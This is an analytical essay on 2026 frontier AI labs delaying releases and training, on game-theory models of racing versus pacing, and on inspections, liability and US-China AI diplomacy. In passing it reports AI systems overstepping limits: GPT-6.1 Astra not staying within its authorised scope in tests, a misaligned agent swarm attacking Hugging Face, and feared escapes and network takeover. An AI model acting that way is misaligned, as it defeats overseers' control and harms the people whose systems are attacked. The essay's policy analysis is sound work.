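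Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Of all the holds, this one most resembles the choice to delay a launch, because the company had a finished, working system and did not release it. But the decision concerned one version of a product, and OpenAI could release another when it was ready.

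On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's latest pause, which did not follow an incident. The company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security for the model and better alignment, so that the model behaves as its developers intend. Smaller research runs continued, which would make up for part of the delay, and he said that Anthropic would extend it if security was not good enough by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow.

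### Did anyone lose ground?

The table compares the main holds with what competitors released at about the same time. Information on the autumn releases comes from two blog posts, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* and thezvi's *AI #196*, and on the others from reports by Axios, Hindustan Times, 9to5Mac and 9to5Google.

| What the company held back | When | Competitors' releases around that time |
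|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | February to June | Meta's Muse Spark |
| OpenAI: training of its next models | two weeks in summer; largest run until 28 August | Meta's Muse Glimmer, xAI's Grok 4.6 |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | late September to 1 October | Anthropic's Opus 5.5; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | planned for October | Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
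| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November to January | OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, Google's Gemini Neon |

Competitors kept releasing models, but the companies that held back lost little that outsiders can see. OpenAI released Astra less than a month after saying the model might be critically dangerous, and by late November it had replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 with Astra 6.2. Anthropic kept selling new models and listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion in what UA.News calls the largest stock market debut in history. Its shares rose about 7% on the day it announced the training delay, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy that day. The only direct claim of lost ground is Amodei's estimate of how far the Mythos hold set Anthropic back, which he made while defending the company's record.

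The companies have lost little ground so far by holding back. Most holds lasted between two weeks and two months, while the median leader on Epoch's index keeps first place for about seven weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding something back in August, so neither gained much on the other. A delay in training also takes months to affect products, so the effect of Anthropic's winter delay won't show until well into 2027.

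How much of its lead a company gives up by delaying depends on which rival it has in mind. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. By October, Anthropic was saying that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos. So far, the companies have given up some of their lead over each other but little of the American lead over China.

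The holds also added little general safety if research proceeds at the rate in the earlier examples. With λ at 0.5, a risk of 20% falls to 19.6% after two weeks, 18.9% after six weeks and 16.9% after four months. At the much faster rate that Bostrom expects just after a system is finished, six weeks would cut it to 17.4%. The companies mostly used the time to fix specific faults, such as insecure test environments, which can matter more than an average rate suggests. But the optimal pauses in Bostrom's models at such risks typically last more than a year.

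Outsiders can check very little of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts. The strongest evidence that the delay was real is the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, in which Anthropic told investors that it had put off training a new model for more than a month to guard against theft. A false statement there would expose the company to legal action.

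The stated purpose also makes the delay harder to interpret, because protecting a model from thieves both keeps dangerous technology out of careless hands and preserves the developer's lead. A purely competitive company might have accepted part of the same delay.

Nobody described any of these systems as decisive. A company that held back Mythos or GPT-6.1 risked some revenue and a place in the rankings, while a player that holds back a decisive AI risks a permanent loss. The holds show that companies will wait when they risk little by waiting and their own tests or a public embarrassment give them a reason to. They are weaker evidence about a final launch, where the rival's reward would be far larger.

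Pressure inside the companies may be growing faster than is publicly known. Axios reported in late November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. A later Axios article, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), reported that Amodei confirmed part of this, including that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule. If companies keep building models but release less, each will know less about how close its rivals are.

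### "The Chinese won't pause"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) explained why he had changed his mind. He thought that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. By 2026, he believed, AI was speeding up its own development, and the models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how things go wrong. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The heads of the other large American labs soon backed a slower pace. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) describes this as a stance of safety over growth "even at a cost".

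In his November essay, Amodei called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower work, far more than the American lead over China allows. The blogger thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that safe AI was impossible. A promise to stop means little unless someone is looking for that evidence and has the power to act on it.

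The American government has mostly argued against slowing down. On 8 September, four days before Amodei's first essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and added, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He was predicting that the rival would keep going and valuing the loser's share at zero or below. A player who holds both beliefs has little reason to wait. Bessent was talking about development rather than a launch, but the same beliefs would favour an early launch.

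President Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Eleven weeks after his first essay, Amodei was asking Congress to impose a common pace on every company, but it had passed no new law. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed the request as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford.

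China's public position is less hostile to limits than Bessent's remark suggests, though it has not offered to slow down. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. Axios and Reuters reported that after Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and Washington announced a channel for reporting incidents. Such talks could show each side how seriously the other takes the danger, but the agreement to hold them doesn't reveal what either government is doing in its laboratories.

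Bessent may be right about China, but American officials have misjudged rivals before, in both directions. They overestimated the German bomb project for more than two years after Speer scaled it back. Then Groves predicted that the Soviet Union would need up to twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four.

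## What would let each side afford to wait?

A government that expects its rival to press on regardless, as Bessent does, has little reason to wait. It might change its mind if the danger gave the rival its own reason to slow down. Otherwise, the rival's launch would have to become less likely, launching would have to become worse for whoever launches, or coming second would have to become less harmful.

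### Restraint without a treaty

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full-speed development. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. After that, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pausing doesn't remove the risk until safety research catches up with the systems already built.

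The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety research does. Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 50% a year and cuts its rival's by 25%, and safety research moves at half that speed. Profits then grow by 25% a year if both firms race and by 12.5% if both pace. If the yearly rate of disaster is below 0.125, about a 12% chance within the year, the extra growth is worth the risk. Pacing can't last, because either firm can get the gains from racing by racing on its own.

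Above that rate, both firms would rather pace. But a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down would lose half of its 50% growth by pacing, so it keeps racing until the rate passes 0.25, which is about a 22% chance. Racing and pacing are both equilibria between the two rates, and only pacing is an equilibrium above 0.25. The table applies the paper's formulas to other speeds of safety research.

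| Speed of safety research, as a share of full-speed development | Only racing is stable if the yearly chance of disaster is below | Only pacing is stable if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 33% |
| 50% | 12% | 22% |
| 80% | 5% | 10% |

These figures assume that the danger stays the same no matter how far the firms get ahead of safety research. If the danger grows with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant rate, and the same limits apply. Nobody has measured such a rate for real companies.

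In the middle range, neither firm can bring about joint pacing by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader slows to the safe pace, its rival keeps racing until it catches up, and then both race. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. That difference is so small that a leader that cared even a little about harm to others might slow down anyway.

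In the pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead by holding back, because the firm behind races until it catches up. The leader accepts this only if capabilities aren't too far ahead of safety research. Otherwise, safety research would take so long to catch up, with the danger present throughout, that both firms race instead. This favours slowing down early. Amodei argued the opposite about 2023, because he thought AI models were then too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. The pacing model can't be used to settle this disagreement, since it assumes that safety research always moves at the same speed.

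### Safety research, patience and secrecy

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research raises the speed at which a firm can develop without danger. A careful firm then gives up less growth, which makes pacing easier to sustain. But if the danger grows steadily with the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research almost keeps up with full-speed development. Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, found that making a technology safer can tempt states to deploy it too soon, because it reduces the danger of a reckless deployment.

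Patience also favours pacing when the danger grows over time, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years of a race. When the danger is constant, patience does not change the limits.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm's new capabilities become visible to its rival, and start to earn money, only after a delay. With safety research at half speed, a firm that secretly races for a year gains a six-month lead over a rival that is pacing. It keeps that lead even if the rival then starts racing too. The next table gives the longest delay at which two firms can still pace together, using the profit figures above and discounting future profits at 30% a year.

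| Chance of disaster within a year | Longest delay that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| below 12% | pacing fails even without a delay |
| 13% | 8 months |
| 15% | 22 months |
| 20% | about 7 years |
| above 22% | any delay |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators work on site and follow their unreleased systems. They give the example of METR, one of the organisations that reviewed OpenAI's safeguards.

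The agreement that suits the firms best may not be the safest. If profits grow fast enough with a firm's own progress, the two can earn more by taking turns running ahead of safety research than by pacing. The public would bear the extra risk.

### Inspections

Pacing concerns how fast players build. A player with a finished system still has to decide whether to launch, and each of these instruments changes a different part of that decision:

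| Instrument | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Inspections and outside evaluators | the rival's launch rate, as the player estimates it |
| Liability posted in advance | the launcher's own loss |
| Technology-sharing pact | the rival's launch rate and the loser's share |
| Windfall clause | the loser's share, if the donations benefit the loser |
| Threat of sabotage | the chance that a rival's launch succeeds |

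Tan suggests monitoring the hardware that trains AI systems, requiring independent safety audits, and requiring developers to show how their systems reach decisions. Suppose that, before any such inspection, a player thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is secretly preparing to launch. In the running example, the player launches if it puts that chance above a threshold, which is 45% if it considers the rival's system as safe as its own and 22.5% if it considers the rival's system only 60% safe. An inspection that finds nothing lowers its estimate of that chance. The table shows how often inspections would have to catch real preparations for a clean report to persuade the player to wait.

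| Suspicion before the inspection | Rival equally safe | Rival only 60% safe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 88% |
| 90% | 91% | 97% |

Even poor inspections can reassure a player that moderately suspects its rival of running a secret programme and trusts the rival's safety work. A player that is almost sure the programme exists, or thinks the rival is careless about safety, needs nearly perfect inspections.

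If an inspection found preparations, the player would launch at once. Tan warns of this sprint near the end of a race, and it is why he would combine inspections with a promise to share the prize.

### Money the launcher would lose

Tan proposes to counter the cancellation effect with a loss that falls only on the launcher. Before launching, a developer would have to put money in escrow or in a catastrophe bond, a security that pays out if a defined event occurs. That event can't be the catastrophe itself, since there might be nobody left to collect, so Tan proposes that the developer lose the money if it launches without an independent safety certificate.

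Tan calculates how large the deposit must be for players to launch no earlier than a planner who counted both players' losses would. Since D cancels, only the deposit deters a player, so it must equal the total loss the planner counts, 2D. In the running example, that is 40, ten times the prize. Tan accepts that for a real global catastrophe, 2D would be more than any company or government owns.

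Tan's formula doesn't match his description of the scheme. In the formula, the launcher loses the deposit only if its system escapes control. In his description, it loses the deposit by launching without a certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. A certain loss deters more than a possible one, so under his description the deposit need only be 2(1 − π)D, or 8 in the example. That is still far too much to deposit when D is the loss of civilisation.

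A smaller deposit can be enough for a particular prize. A player launches first only if it is sure enough that its rival will launch. The table shows how sure it must be in the running example, where the prize is 4 and the two systems are equally safe.

| Deposit | Lost only if the system escapes | Lost by any uncertified launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2.2 | 56% | never launches |
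| 5 | 70% | never launches |
| 11 | never launches | never launches |

If the player instead thinks that losing to a safe rival is as bad as winning is good, the deposit forfeited for any uncertified launch has to rise from 2.2 to 5.4, more than the prize. Tan concedes that a leader in this position may treat the lost money as a fair price for dominance. He thinks liability works best against severe but survivable accidents, where D is finite and a regulator can set a meaningful amount. The scheme also needs a regulator with power over the developer, and no regulator could make the United States or China pay a deposit.

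### Sharing knowledge instead of paying

A leader could also pay its rival to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, explains why this often fails. A rival that receives a single payment can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once its lead has grown so large that the rival is no longer a threat. The rival can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal from the start.

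Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share knowledge instead. In their model, two states make a series of ordinary AI discoveries until one turns out to be a transformative system. Research can cause accidents that harm both states. Under the pact, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one it has already tested. If either side breaks the deal, both race. The laggard never falls further behind, so its threat to resume racing stays credible and the leader has a lasting reason to keep the deal. Accidents are also less frequent because only one state does research.

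Whether the states can agree depends on how large the lead is. In one example, both accept the pact when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and with a lead of three or more, the leader would rather not share. When Stafford and Trager cut the loss from coming second to a quarter, the leader refuses the pact whatever the size of its lead, because it has less to fear from a race. Higher stakes can make a pact easier to reach, as long as ordinary discoveries are not so valuable that both sides insist on making their own.

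The pact can sometimes survive without inspections. A laggard could do secret research while still receiving the leader's discoveries, but this isn't worthwhile if the decisive discovery is probably a long way off or accidents are frequent and severe. This suggests that cheating becomes more tempting as the race nears its end. The pact also requires the laggard to accept second place. If second place means subjugation, only a laggard with little chance of winning would agree. Once the laggard had stopped, the leader could wait for safety research without risking its lead, but the pact doesn't require it to wait.

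Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transferring nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building a bomb within ten years. The superpowers added articles promising the non-nuclear states help with civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have.

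It is unclear how much of this is due to the promised help. Some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to seek weapons, although one finds that joining the treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme. The treaty came after the first bombs, so the superpowers were protecting an advantage they already had. A pact on decisive AI would have to persuade a state to stop racing before anyone had won.

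American policy is moving away from such a pact. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that President Trump has made clear he doesn't want to share the American lead with China. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington stepped up restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the two presidents met in November.

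### What the proposals of 2026 require

Fudenberg and Koh list a July 2026 open letter in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked for tools to pace AI development. The letter binds nobody, including the signatories' employers.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further in September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and finally global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators could shorten the delay before a rival learns of a secret sprint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic did with its earlier promise to pause.

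Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

US officials and the companies set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed that by the end of December it would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will check that its models don't get into other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

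None of these milestones limits how fast a company may develop its systems or when it may launch one. The companies also hire their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them. Her firm sells such audits, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question also matters for the launch decision, because an audit can make a rival less afraid only if the rival sees the result and trusts the auditor. The published milestones don't include telling competitors anything.

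The United States and China were due to continue their agreed dialogue on AI in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The dialogue's channel for reporting incidents still needed rules in the autumn. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country was one likely trigger.

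Such a channel could prevent a launch caused by a misunderstanding. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked Chinese networks, a prompt warning could stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. The channel would not reveal a launch that either government meant to keep secret.

A fuller exchange about safety could do more. On 10 November, Bessent said both sides expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). In the running example, a player that raises its estimate of the rival's safety from 60% to 80% waits to launch until its suspicion reaches 45% rather than 22.5%. Knowing that a rival has good tests would help only if the player also believed the rival used them.

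The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That limits how armed forces use AI but not what a company or government may build, and a person could still decide to launch a decisive system too early.

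A wider treaty looked unlikely at the start of December. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed any global regulation that might restrain superintelligence, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, Yeni Şafak reported in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as current relations allow, VOA reported.

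### Incumbents, cheats and outsiders

Critics of government limits say the leading companies would gain most from them, and Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz for the concern that intervention could protect established firms' profits. The concern is reasonable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a slower pace only when it is worth more to them than racing, so any pact they keep willingly will also be profitable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues even find that having fewer competitors can make a race safer. But a company can gain from a limit even when the danger is real. Its gain is a reason for someone other than the companies to set the pace, particularly since firms may earn most by taking turns running ahead of safety research.

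Cheating is more serious near the end of a race, when a small secret lead could be decisive and there may be no time to punish the cheat. Governments would therefore need their best inspections at that stage, but Tan warns that this is also when bad news from an inspection could set off a sprint.

A pact among American companies could still help, even though it would also leave out their Chinese competitors. Suppose an American developer with an 80% safe system faces three American rivals and one Chinese rival, each with a 60% safe system and an 18% chance of launching within the year. Under the launch rule, this developer launches once it sees more than a 32% chance that a rival will launch within the year. (The 22.5% threshold used above is lower because it leaves out the safety gained by waiting.) With four rivals that chance is about 55%, so the developer launches immediately. If the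 three American rivals credibly agree to wait, the chance falls to 18% and the developer waits too. But if the Chinese rival alone had more than a 32% chance of launching within the year, the American pact would make no difference.

The outsider also catches up while the others wait. Suppose the American companies used their whole lead over China, which Amodei estimates at 6 to 12 months at most, for a joint pause, and safety improved at the rate in the running example. Their risk would fall from 20% to 15.6% after six months or to 12.1% after twelve. A launch in that example breaks even at 12.5%, so they would need almost the whole twelve months to stop expecting a loss.
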